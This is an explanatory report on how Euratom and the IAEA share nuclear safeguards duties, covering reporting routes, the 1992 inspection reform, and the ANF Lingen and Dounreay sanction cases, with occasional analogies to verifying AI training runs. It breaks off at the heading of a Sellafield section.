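The settlement is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. Its parties are the IAEA, the Community and those Community members without nuclear weapons. Seven states signed it, including Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community. Later members have joined the same agreement instead of negotiating their own. The IAEA's index to the text lists their accessions, from Greece in 1982 to Croatia in 2017.

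In Article 1 the states promise to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The promise has to come from the states because they, not the Community, are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Article 3 the Community promises to cooperate with the IAEA in establishing that nobody has diverted the material to nuclear explosives. The same article requires the IAEA to verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", partly through independent measurements and observations.

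Under the 1973 agreement, the Community takes on most of the practical duties that the IAEA's template gives to a state. It supplies the design information, arranges for plants to keep records and files the reports. The legal reason, stated in the preamble, is that the member states had already given the common institutions powers that can take effect directly in national law. If governments had kept responsibility for reporting to the IAEA, they would have needed either a second set of reports from their plants or copies of those the Commission already had.

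The agreement also partly addresses the charge of self-inspection. The IAEA must take account of how effective the Community's safeguards are when it decides how much to inspect, so the Community gets lighter inspection only as long as the IAEA finds those safeguards effective. Article 81 lists what the IAEA should consider, including whether plant operators are functionally independent of the Community's safeguards, how promptly reports arrive, and whether the reports agree with the IAEA's own verification.

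### From the plant to Luxembourg to Vienna

Suppose the cylinder of Dutch uranium from the earlier example reaches the fuel plant on 10 March. The staff measure 1,499.4 kg of uranium and enter it in the ledger as a batch, with the date, the area it came from, and the weight of the fissile uranium-235, which at 4 percent is 59,976 grams. They also record the 0.6 kg difference from the Dutch company's figure in the accounts.

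The company includes the cylinder in its March inventory change report, which must reach the Commission's safeguards office in Luxembourg by 15 April. Under Article 6 of the protocol to the 1973 agreement, the Community collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts, and checks and analyses the information. During these checks, the Commission matches the cylinder with the Dutch company's declared shipment.

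Under Article 7 of the protocol, the Community then produces its own monthly inventory change report for the IAEA, in a format the two bodies have agreed. The Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate set of detailed rules, set the deadline. If the deadline were 30 days, as in the IAEA's template, the Community would have to send the March report to Vienna by 30 April, and the Commission would have about two weeks for its checks. The cylinder counts as a domestic receipt even though it has crossed a border, because the agreement treats all the participating states as one territory.

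In Vienna, the IAEA adds the cylinder to its own inventory of material under safeguards. It asks the Community to explain anything unclear in the report. Twice a year it sends the Community a statement of the stock its books show for each material balance area, so that the two bodies can find where their accounts differ. After the plant's yearly count, the Community also forwards the material balance report and the list of batches, as Article 8 of the protocol requires. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area gives the amount of material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure.

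Plant operators report directly to Euratom in Luxembourg, which passes their figures to the IAEA. The figures therefore go through one intermediary, as they would in a country where the state does the reporting. For the IAEA, the main difference is that Euratom serves many countries and sees both ends of a shipment between them, so it can correct many honest mistakes before they reach Vienna.

An intermediary could also conceal a problem, so the IAEA's own access to the plant matters. Its inspectors compare the Community's reports with the plant's records and can measure the uranium themselves. If the Commission altered a figure, the inspectors would see that it didn't match the plant's ledger, unless the company had altered the ledger too. Even then, the altered figure would have to match the inspectors' measurements of the stock to escape detection.

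### Drawings that need not leave

Design information follows a similar route. The Community collects it with a questionnaire agreed with the IAEA, and the two bodies examine it together. They use it to decide where to draw the material balance areas and where to measure the uranium.

Some of these drawings would be valuable to a competitor or to a government that wanted to build a similar plant. Article 8(c) therefore allows the Community to ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the Community's premises. The Community then does not have to send the documents to Vienna, but must keep them readily available for the IAEA to examine again. States have the same right under the IAEA's template.

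The arrangement resembles the Commission's own practice of leaving sensitive drawings at the plant. Its disadvantage is that IAEA analysts who later become suspicious have no copy on file to compare with new evidence and must go back to see the drawing.

Under another provision, the Community or the state can ask for a special material balance area around a secret manufacturing step. Inspectors can then account for the uranium going in and coming out while learning less about the step itself.

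### If the IAEA cannot verify

If the fuel plant loses a drum of uranium, the company reports the loss to the Commission. If the possible loss is above an agreed limit, the Community must then send the IAEA a special report without delay. The IAEA can make a special inspection if the Community's explanations and its own routine inspections do not give it enough information. But it needs the Community's agreement to see places or records beyond those the ordinary rules allow.

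Under Article 18, if the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the Community or a state to take that step immediately, even if the parties are already in a formal dispute.

Under Article 19, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion of material, without having to prove that anyone has diverted it. The Board may then report the matter to the IAEA's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It must give the Community or the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A panel of five arbitrators can settle most disputes under the agreement, but not a dispute over such a finding.

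Both articles refer to the Community or a state "in so far as either Party is individually concerned", but they do not list which failures concern which party. Late reports would presumably be the Community's responsibility, because it files them. A state would be responsible if inspectors could not enter the country because it had not issued them visas. Missing plutonium could easily concern both the Community and the state.

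The Board cannot use either article against the operator, which answers to the Commission under Community law. The Community and the states answer to the IAEA. Operators file without going through their governments, but the governments are still bound by the commitment that the figures are used to check. A treaty on AI training runs could divide responsibilities in the same way, with developers filing the declarations and states still answering for compliance.

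### What states declare for themselves

The 1973 agreement deals mainly with declared material. Iraq's secret programme, discovered in 1991, showed how much such safeguards could miss. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the IAEA's response, from a review of the whole safeguards system to the committee that negotiated a model for a new protocol in 1996 and 1997. The new protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access, so that it can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

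The European Commission's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) is Euratom's version of the additional protocol. It covers research, equipment and buildings that may contain no nuclear material. The Commission's system of accounts is of little help with these, so the states and the Community divide the declarations between them.

| Information | Who declares it to the IAEA |
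|---|---|
| Research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material and that the state funds, authorises or controls | State |
| Manufacture of listed items, such as centrifuge parts | State |
| Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | State |
| Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | State |
| Uranium mines and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Community |
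| Large stocks of uranium or thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Community |
| Material exempt from ordinary safeguards | Community |
| Every building on a nuclear site | State and Community |
| Certain radioactive waste on which safeguards have ended | State and Community |

The Community mostly declares nuclear material, while the states mostly declare the activities around it. The 2025 regulation divides reporting in a similar way, since the Council kept equipment and technology out of the companies' reporting duties.

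The states' declarations are weakest on private research. If a company studies uranium enrichment without using nuclear material, and the state neither funds nor controls the work, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA about it. The IAEA then depends on what a government can find out about its own companies, and the Commission has no parallel accounts of the work.

The state and the Community must both give the IAEA a description of the buildings on each site, including a map. The site representative gathers this information and sends the Commission the yearly update by 1 April. The IAEA must receive its update by 15 May, which leaves about six weeks to check the information and send it on. A state can also transfer some of its other duties under the protocol to the Commission, if the Commission accepts and both inform the other parties.

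The states must let the IAEA's inspectors in. The inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building. They can visit selected places to make sure nothing is undeclared, or go to a particular location to resolve a question about what the state or the Community has told them. They may not use this access to check every declaration systematically.

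The parties signed the protocol on 22 September 1998, but it did not take effect until 30 April 2004. It required formal notification from the Community and all thirteen participating states, though they could apply it provisionally in the meantime. A joint agreement saves the IAEA from managing a separate arrangement with each country, but one slow national procedure can delay any change for everyone.

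### France's separate agreement

The 1973 agreement covers only Community members without nuclear weapons, so France has a separate agreement with the Community and the IAEA, which the IAEA published in 1981 as INFCIRC/290. French civil plants report to the Commission like those in other member states, but the IAEA applies its safeguards only to material that France has offered for the purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards.

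France and the United Kingdom also signed their own additional protocols in 1998. Declarations by nuclear-weapon states can help the IAEA notice undeclared work in other countries. Under the UK government's text of the British protocol, for example, the UK had to declare the manufacture of listed items only where it was linked to fuel-cycle work in a state without nuclear weapons.

France's separate status also affects the fuel plant's exports. Fuel sent to France leaves the territory of the 1973 agreement, unlike fuel sent to Finland, so the Community must notify the IAEA before any shipment to France of more than one effective kilogram. This is why the plant has to give the Commission advance notice. The IAEA could make a special inspection of the same fuel before it was exported to a country outside the Community, such as Switzerland, but the agreement exempts transfers within the Community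 from these inspections. Because France is part of the Community, the IAEA receives only the notice for shipments there.

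## Two inspectorates in the same plants: the 1992 reform

Under the 1973 agreement, both the Commission and the IAEA sent inspectors to the fuel plant. The agreement's protocol was supposed to keep them from duplicating each other's work, but by 1990 they were duplicating much of it. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to divide the work.

### Inspectors watching inspectors

Under Article 14 of the protocol, IAEA inspectors had to work by observing the Commission's inspectors whenever this was enough for the Agency's purposes. During a plant's yearly count in the late 1970s, for example, a Commission inspector might weigh selected drums and sample the powder while an IAEA inspector watched. IAEA inspectors could do a task themselves if the two bodies had specified it beforehand, or if something unforeseen made it "essential and urgent".

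The agreement, as the IAEA published it, also required the Commission to tell the IAEA before a visit the number, types and contents of the items its inspectors would check, so that the IAEA could decide whether to send someone. Afterwards the Commission handed over its inspectors' working papers, or an inspection report if nobody from the IAEA had come. The two bodies normally took their samples together, from the same randomly chosen batches.

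The Commission and the IAEA also agreed a maximum amount of inspection for each plant. This limit applied only while the Commission kept up its own reports and inspections, so if the Commission had quietly cut back, the IAEA could have sent more inspectors into the plant.

Observation needs two people for one person's job. It is also a fairly weak check, because an observer can read a scale's display but has less chance to find out whether the scale is accurate. The protocol partly addressed this by requiring the two bodies to agree on how to check the reference standards. Inspectors from both bodies later worked in joint teams at some types of plant.

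### What the duplication cost

Inspectorates measure their effort in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, so a two-hour visit counts as a full person-day.

*Safeguards in the European Union*, written in 1995 by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two officials in the IAEA's safeguards department, gives the agency's figures for inspection effort. The IAEA was using 650 person-days a year for joint-team inspections at one plant that made mixed-oxide fuel (a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides) and about 400 at another. At a plant that made low-enriched uranium fuel, it was using 450 person-days a year under the observation regime.

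The inspection effort at the uranium plant is the hardest to justify. Plutonium is a reason to have inspectors at a mixed-oxide plant much of the time, but this plant held only low-enriched uranium. Even so, 450 person-days a year meant about two IAEA inspectors there every working day, in addition to the Commission's inspectors.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these three plants extreme cases, but they accounted for half of the approximately 3,000 person-days a year that the IAEA spent in the Community's non-nuclear-weapon states in 1990-91. When the two bodies reviewed the arrangements in 1991, they found that the IAEA was inspecting far more intensively inside the Community than outside it.

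Laboratory work was also duplicated. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material in the Community. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that the Commission took at least as many, which would make more than 600, and they judge that about half would have been enough. The protocol required both bodies to sample the same batches, so the extra samples mostly provided a second laboratory's analysis of the same drums. Each body was also developing its own video surveillance system.

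All of this was visible at the time, and since 1973 the agreement had provided for a Liaison Committee that had to meet at least once a year to review how well the two bodies were coordinating. Reform may have been delayed partly because each body paid for its own inspectors, so neither saw the total cost. By 1991 the IAEA had stronger reasons to economise. Its main contributors had held its budget growth close to inflation since the mid-1980s, Iraq had shown that the agency needed to look for undeclared programmes, and the break-up of the Soviet Union was about to give it new states to inspect.

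### One job, one person

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended ending both the observation and the joint-team arrangements. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Commissioner Cardoso e Cunha signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

The reform's main rule was "one job, one person". For example, one inspector from either inspectorate would weigh a drum, and both inspectorates would use the result. Joint teams had often worked this way informally. The two inspectorates also agreed to use common instruments and procedures, share laboratories, train inspectors together and replace inspectors with equipment where they could.

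The difficulty is that the IAEA has to reach its own conclusion. Simply accepting the Commission's measurements would have revived the old charge of self-inspection. Blix told the Agency's Board in June 1992 that a genuine partnership would be acceptable, but not one "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and meet its own safeguards goals.

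The approach therefore added quality control to the division of labour. One simple form of quality control is to repeat some of the work. As an invented illustration, suppose a Commission inspector measures 100 drums and an IAEA inspector measures 10 of them again, chosen at random. If the original figures are wrong for 20 drums, the chance that none of those 20 is among the ten is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

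The IAEA would therefore find at least one wrong figure about 90 percent of the time, with 110 measurements in all instead of the 200 needed for full duplication. If the figure for only one drum is wrong, the IAEA's chance of finding it drops to 10 percent. That is tolerable for low-enriched uranium, since one drum holds far too little for a weapon. It is less acceptable for plutonium, because the IAEA treats 8 kg as potentially enough for a bomb, so inspectors would have to repeat a larger share of the measurements.

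Ordinary power reactors are an example of how much work the two inspectorates shared. Each reactor had one full inventory check a year and three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, plus any visits needed to verify shipments of used fuel. A single inspector from either body could make the quarterly visits. The Commission's inspector could install and remove the sealed surveillance units the IAEA relied on, because the units were built to show signs of tampering and carried devices that recorded where they had been. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the footage together in Luxembourg.

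This comes close to the delegation that Blix had ruled out. The difference is that the IAEA doesn't have to trust the person who handled the camera, as long as its equipment can reveal whether anyone interfered with it. In 1995 engineers were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems.

### How much the reform saved

Thorstensen and Chitumbo report large reductions by the mid-1990s.

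| IAEA inspection effort | Person-days a year, 1990-91 | Person-days a year, after the reform |
|---|---:|---:|
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 400 | 290 |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All plants in the Community's non-nuclear-weapon states | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The reform caused only part of the fall of 1,800 person-days, because two large plants had also shut down. Thorstensen and Chitumbo don't say how much of it came from the closures. The three plants in the table account for about 800 of the 1,800 person-days. Even there, the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating, and inspectors had dropped a labour-intensive scheme for following and balancing individual mixes of material.

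The German uranium plant is better evidence. The two bodies limited inspections at such plants to one inventory check and at most five shorter visits a year, and normally sent one inspector on the shorter visits. But part of this saving came from dropping visits that the IAEA's own criteria had never required, rather than from sharing. The Agency could presumably have dropped those visits without a new partnership.

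At the second mixed-oxide plant, the plan was for inspectors to be present four or five days a month instead of continuously, once instruments could do the remaining work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected this to reduce the inspection effort to 150 person-days.

These figures count only the IAEA's inspectors. If the Commission's inspectors took over some of the jobs, the combined effort fell by less than the table suggests. The figures also don't measure whether inspectors became better or worse at noticing a diversion. The IAEA used some of the time it saved in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

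In 1997, after five years of the new approach, Euratom's safeguards directorate took a similar view of the old arrangements, which it thought had wasted the IAEA's resources. It credited the reform with formalising a division of labour that inspectors had already found practical.

### Fewer visits, less notice

The next large change came from the additional protocol, which took effect in the EU in 2004 and gave the IAEA wider access. Once the IAEA has used that access to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion"), it can relax some routine checks under a regime called integrated safeguards. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced arrangements for every non-nuclear-weapon state in the EU with significant nuclear activities.

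A state can't do much with diverted reactor fuel unless it also has a secret plant to process it, so the IAEA can take longer to notice missing fuel if it is reasonably sure that no such plant exists. For used fuel at power reactors, the IAEA can extend the detection time from three months to a year, which removes the main reason for the quarterly visits in the 1992 scheme. In exchange, inspectors make some visits with little or no notice, so that an operator can never be sure of a period without inspections.

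Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues surveyed national authorities about how this worked in practice in *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States* (2021). In Belgium, the total number of inspections fell after a trial of unannounced visits in 2016 and 2017, although it rose again in 2019. Finland also reported fewer joint inspections. But in France, inspection effort at the power company EDF's reactors rose by about 60 percent after the Commission began unannounced visits there in 2013. Unannounced inspections therefore do not reliably save work, although the French visits were the Commission's own and served a somewhat different purpose from the IAEA's.

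Integrated safeguards are now the normal arrangement for states with a clean record. Of the 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024, 71 were under integrated safeguards, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The EU still supports the approach, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

### Partner, or the state's representative?

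The 1992 reform treated the Commission as an inspectorate alongside the IAEA. But the Commission also files the accounts that the IAEA checks, a job the state does in most countries. Calvez and colleagues write that in some countries the Commission in effect represents the state when the IAEA visits, while the Commission's inspectors are also there to draw independent conclusions.

These roles can conflict. A partner shares its cameras and findings, whereas a party under inspection would not normally service the cameras. The IAEA has also moved towards the State-level concept, under which it plans its work around everything it knows about a state, not just a standard list of checks for each type of plant. This fits a little awkwardly with an agreement that treats many states as one territory with one set of accounts. According to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*, the two bodies revised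 their partnership arrangements for the main types of plant when integrated safeguards came in, and the elements of the 1992 approach then came under scrutiny again because of the State-level concept.

Finland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia also send their own safeguards inspectors into plants, although the European Commission describes Euratom safeguards as an exclusive competence of the Community. An operator in those countries may therefore see three inspectorates. Sweden's inspectors accompany the international ones, while France and Belgium have no national safeguards inspectorate.

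Countries differ even on whether the Commission's inspectors attend when the IAEA uses its wider access under the additional protocol. They always attend in Belgium, Hungary, Ireland and Latvia, sometimes in Finland, Sweden, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, and not in France. Calvez and colleagues link some of these differences to whether a country has its own safeguards inspectorate or a dedicated contact office. Direct reporting determines who files the accounts but leaves open who speaks for the country when an inspector asks about something that is not in them.

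### Inspections and staff today

Recent figures are patchy, and the best total for Euratom is still Södersten's count for 2014. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice AST Euratom inspector* (2026) gives a partial update. One of the Commission's two inspection units has 40 staff in four teams and covers several hundred places, including reactors, used-fuel stores and research centres. Recruits need some technical or scientific background but not nuclear expertise, because the Commission trains them.

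Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Calendar days are not the same as person-days of inspection, so this total isn't directly comparable with the 1,200 figure from the 1990s.

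Inspection counts can differ between sources. Calvez and colleagues received a figure of around 400 IAEA inspections a year for Japan, while the Agency's report for 2019 gives 279. They suggest that people may have counted differently. Their survey covers ten Euratom countries, but not Germany or Spain.

According to the survey, the Commission carries out the vast majority of its inspections in the non-nuclear-weapon states jointly with the IAEA. But in France, it carries out about 300 inspections a year alone and about 20 that involve the IAEA.

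Equipment continues to take over inspectors' work. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) describes a tool that the Commission's scientists built to review surveillance footage. The tool cuts the number of events a person has to check by 98 percent, without missing the ones that matter.

### What a second inspectorate is worth

The Commission's inspectors make the most difference in France, where they do nearly all the international inspection. The IAEA checks only what France has offered for inspection, so without Euratom most French civil plants would have hardly any outside inspectors. Daures (2010), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security in the European Union*, lists Euratom's identical coverage of states with and without nuclear weapons among the system's distinctive features.

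In a country like Belgium, the case for two inspectorates rests more on their different audiences. The Commission can punish a company, while the IAEA can reassure the Russian or Chinese government. Neither body could easily do the other's job, however good its inspectors were.

A second inspector may also catch what the first one missed. If each has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a falsified record, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it only 4 percent of the time. The 1992 reform gave up part of this benefit. When one person does the job, the chance of a miss rises back towards 20 percent, and quality control recovers only some of the difference. Shared instruments have a similar effect, because a badly calibrated detector gives both bodies the same wrong reading.

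The reform was probably a good trade. Two inspectors checking the same scale tend to make the same mistakes, so the old arrangement was less safe than the 4 percent figure implies, and it tied up inspectors whom the IAEA needed in places it knew much less about. Operators also gained, with fewer visits and one agreed procedure instead of conflicting requests, though they had to send more precise production plans in advance.

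If a regional regulator and a global body both checked AI training runs, they would have to decide, as the nuclear inspectors did, whether to share their tools, in this case the software that reads a data centre's logs. Sharing it would spare developers from installing two programs, but a developer that learned to fool the shared one could deceive both bodies. The nuclear inspectors' compromise would carry over fairly well. The two bodies would use the same software, but each would test it separately and keep the right to repeat any measurement.

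## ANF Lingen, 1990: a sanction imposed directly on a company

When an operator breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can punish it without going through its government. The Commission appears to have first used this power in 1990, against a German fuel maker that had sent three boxes of uranium to the United States by mistake.

### Four sanctions and no fines

Article 83 of the treaty, in EUR-Lex's text, lists four sanctions in order of severity:

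- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board, whom the Commission and the company's government choose together;
- withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The list contains no fine, which leaves a wide gap between the mild sanctions and the severe ones. Many companies receive no special benefits that the Commission could withdraw, so the next step after a warning is to have outsiders give orders inside the plant. A fuel plant would have to shut down if the Commission took away its uranium.

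The Commission chooses the sanction, but the member states must make sure the company complies and corrects its violation. A company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, and the appeal automatically suspends the sanction, an exception to the treaty's usual rule. The Commission or the member state concerned can then ask the Court to order immediate enforcement.

These powers cover only the safeguards chapter. If a company breaks another part of the treaty, Article 145 (EUR-Lex text) requires the Commission to call on the company's national government to have the company punished. Euratom's founders therefore made safeguards an exception for both punishment and reporting.

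### How three boxes of uranium reached America

Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH (ANF Lingen) made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany. It received uranium from its American parent company in Richland and sent back the empty containers. According to the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the plant had about 200 employees and had handled more than 350 of these consignments since 1979 without a similar mistake.

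According to *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990), staff moved a pallet out of storage on 8 May 1990 to get one of the four boxes in its two containers. They took out the box, put the pallet down outside near the empty containers, and forgot about it. The three remaining boxes weighed about 147 kg together and held uranium enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95 percent.

Three days later, another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland. The containers on the forgotten pallet had labels warning of radioactive material, but because of where they stood, the employee assumed they were empty and replaced the labels with ones for empty containers. An ordinary haulage lorry took them to Luxembourg airport that evening, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle the next day. They reached Richland by road on 15 May. A routine radiation check there revealed the uranium, and the seals showed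 that nobody could have removed any of it.

The American company told ANF Lingen the same day. Until then, nobody at Lingen had noticed that the boxes were gone. ANF Lingen told the Commission's safeguards directorate on 16 May. The Commission matched shipments with receipts, but this could not have revealed the loss because nobody had declared a shipment. The plant's yearly stocktaking would probably have revealed it, but that accounting period ran until 4 July.

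The quantity was small by safeguards standards. Even if the full weight of the boxes is counted as uranium, it comes to less than 0.2 effective kilograms, and the general rule required advance notice only for exports above one effective kilogram. But ANF Lingen had broken the Commission's 1985 particular safeguard provisions for its plant, which required notice of smaller exports too.

### Why the Commission went beyond a warning

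The European Commission heard the company in Brussels in July and adopted its decision on 1 August. It found that ANF Lingen had failed to give notice of an export, record the change in its stock, and keep proper operating records of the quantity and composition of the material.

The Commission considered the breach objectively serious because the company had broken essential rules and made it impossible for the Commission to do its job on exports, a field it considered particularly important. The uranium could also "very easily" be enriched further. On the subjective side, it found that the company had not acted intentionally and had diverted nothing. The company's yearly count supported this, since the books and the physical stock differed by only about 0.1 percent of the stock.

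The Commission nevertheless saw a series of negligent acts, made possible mainly by the lack of a second check at the plant. One person's assumption about a pallet had been enough to send uranium abroad. ANF Lingen shipped containers regularly and meant to continue, so the same thing could happen again. The Commission considered a warning too mild for such a serious breach and placed the company under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows.

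### What the administrators did

The Commission needed Germany's agreement on the choice of administrators and had set a deadline of 15 August. The German government agreed in a letter of that date. *Commission Decision 90/465/Euratom* (1990), adopted five days later, put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada as deputies. Their term ran from 21 August to 21 December.

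Their powers were broad but covered only safeguards. They could see every document, enter every office, bring in outside help and give managers or staff "any instructions whatsoever". They were to check the company's internal safeguards rules, change them if necessary, and supervise how staff applied them. They had no say over what the company made or sold, and the company kept its full legal responsibility. Within eight days of finishing, they had to send the Commission an assessment.

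Much of the work apparently concerned a computerised monitoring system that the company was setting up with the administrators. The Commission told the European Court of Justice that the system's results would be decisive for the final assessment. ANF Lingen replied that the system was less important than that and would be running from October anyway. It later argued that the administration had produced only some recommendations. Both made these claims during a lawsuit, so neither is a neutral source on how much the administrators changed.

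The company had begun to correct the problem itself. It decided to mark emptied boxes as empty before they went back into a container, and to check for radiation whenever it loaded empty containers. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993), the company decided on its reorganisation the day after the discovery, and the changes took effect on 1 August, the day of the Commission's decision. The environment ministry of Lower Saxony, the German state where the plant stands, had also visited on 29 May and ordered tighter security.

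### The company's appeal

ANF Lingen appealed on 6 October 1990, in the seventh week of the administrators' term, and the appeal automatically suspended the sanction. The Commission did not ask for immediate enforcement until November. The European Court of Justice granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' term was due to end.

The sanction was therefore formally suspended for two of its four months. This made little difference because the company did not object to the administrators staying. A hostile company could have shut them out for those two months, and perhaps for longer if it had appealed sooner.

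In its order, the Court gave weight to the fact that ANF Lingen had learned of the export from someone else, and noted that the company accepted the need for better monitoring.

The European Court of Justice gave its final ruling, *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993), on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administrators had left. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency summarises the company's three arguments and the Court's reasons for rejecting them.

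ANF Lingen argued first that an unintentional export, caused by a simple error, was not a serious violation. The Court replied that the safeguards regulation defines operators' obligations under the treaty, so any failure to meet them is a violation and can lead to a sanction. The error had also prevented the Commission from knowing at all times how much material the plant's books should show.

The company also argued that the Commission had punished it after the breach was over, when the uranium had already arrived and the new procedures were in place. But Article 83 does not distinguish between continuing and past breaches, and the Court held that the article gives the Commission wide powers so that safeguards work in practice. The opposite ruling would have made the article almost useless against undeclared exports, since an export is usually over before anyone finds out.

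Finally, ANF Lingen called the sanction disproportionate, arguing that it had cooperated and fixed the problem and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. The Court answered that inspectors only verify accounts, whereas administrators can impose changes against the management's will. It added that, despite the company's cooperation, nobody had shown that the Commission would have been fully satisfied with the improvements without the sanction.

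This last part of the judgment is less convincing. It left the company to prove what the Commission would have thought in other circumstances, which is nearly impossible. The Court also treated any disregard of these rules as serious, which gives little guidance on when a warning would be enough. By then the Commission had already responded more mildly in another case.

### A warning for Dounreay

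The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, ran a plant at Dounreay in northern Scotland that recovered uranium from ash, scrap and other residues from making fuel. *Commission Decision 92/194/Euratom* (1992) describes a series of failures there much longer than the one at Lingen.

After a stocktaking in March 1991, Euratom inspectors told the operator that staff were moving uranium without recording it. After further findings, the operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued. In November, another stocktaking showed an "unacceptably high" amount of material unaccounted for. The operator informed the inspectors, shut the plant down in early December and began an internal inquiry.

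The investigation showed how a plant can lose track of uranium without anyone taking it. Staff had not measured the uranium in some of the tanks, the dissolvers or the solvent. They had apparently underestimated the weight of slag and sweepings, sent material to the waste plant without declaring it, and left some items out of the November count. After they washed out the whole plant and counted again, the shortfall was much smaller. By February 1992 it was no longer significantly different from zero, given measurement errors.

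The European Commission found that the operator had broken six articles of the safeguards regulation, including those on measurement, records and reports. The operator had also failed to tell the Commission in advance about changes to the plant's technical characteristics. In March 1992, the Commission sanctioned the operator with a warning. The operator had to report its planned corrections at least two weeks before normal operation resumed, and report how the new accounts were performing no more than a month after it resumed. If the operator failed to correct the faults, the Commission would consider a further sanction.

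ANF Lingen received a heavier sanction than Dounreay, although it had made one mistake in eleven years and reported it within a day. Dounreay's records were unreliable for months, and inspectors had told the operator so more than once. The Commission allowed for the complicated chemistry at Dounreay and credited the operator for investigating the shortfall. But its main reason for the lighter sanction was that the plant had stopped, so there was no immediate danger of a repeat, whereas Lingen was still shipping containers.

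This makes sense if a sanction is meant to prevent the next breach, but it is harder to defend as punishment. The Commission may also have been cautious about sending in administrators again because it was still defending the Lingen decision in court when it dealt with Dounreay, and because it would have needed the British government's agreement to put a British public body under administration.

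### Three known sanctions in fifty years

The Commission numbered the Lingen case XVII-001 and the Dounreay case XVII-002, which suggests that they were the first two. Grunwald (2010), who represented the Commission against ANF Lingen, reports one more sanction in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts*, a survey of Euratom law since 2003. That sanction was a warning to the operator of Sellafield in 2006. The Commission therefore imposed at least three sanctions between 1958 and 2010, two warnings and one placement under administration. None involved withdrawing benefits or nuclear material.

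One explanation is that operators nearly always obey the rules. This fits the absence of any known major diversion and ANF Lingen's quick report of its own mistake. A company that expected to hide the mistake successfully might have asked its parent to send the boxes back quietly.

But some breaches brought no sanction, at least at first. The late and missing reports that Ozga describes came long before case number 001. At Dounreay, inspectors complained in March and August 1991, but the Commission began sanction proceedings only after the November stocktaking went badly wrong. If the count had been closer to the books, the unrecorded transfers might never have led to a published decision.

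The low number of sanctions therefore reflects how the Commission enforces the rules more than how well operators follow them. Inspectors usually point out a fault and expect the operator to correct it. The Commission reserves formal sanctions for cases where this has failed or the fault is alarming. This can work well, since an operator that expects help with an error has less reason to hide it. Sanctions are probably rarer still because the Commission cannot impose fines, which leaves it with no moderate penalty for a company that is merely careless.

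The number of breaches inspectors find would be better evidence. Article 82 requires them to report every infringement to the Commission. Three sanctions in half a century would suggest good compliance if inspectors reported five infringements a year, but great leniency if they reported five hundred.

### Leaving the government out of the accusation

The Commission addressed its decision to ANF Lingen, sent Germany a copy, and never had to claim that Germany had broken a promise. Where operators report through their government, the missing boxes would have made the state's accounts wrong, and the IAEA would have had to take the matter up with the state. Germany could instead treat the affair as one company's carelessness and help correct it without defending its reputation.

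Lower Saxony's ministry had ordered tighter security nine weeks before the Commission acted. Direct reporting did not stop the national authorities from regulating the plant.

The case was politically easy, however, because Germany had nothing to gain from protecting ANF over a mislabelled pallet. A government that wanted to shield a company could refuse to agree on administrators, and the treaty provides no way to appoint them without its agreement. The Commission could still issue a warning without anyone's consent. It could also order the company to surrender its uranium, but it would depend on the same government to enforce the order. Anyone drafting a similar power over AI developers would have to decide whether to let governments veto the appointment of administrators.

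## Sellafield, 2004 to 2009: when the company and the state both had to act

Sellafield is a nuclear site in Cumbria, north-west England, that stores used reactor fuel and reprocesses it to separate out the plutonium. In the early 2000s, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company owned by the British government, operated the site. In 2004 the European Commission ordered the government to deal with an old storage pond there. In 2006 the Commission warned the operating company, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield, about its nuclear material accounts.

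### A pond the inspectors could not see into

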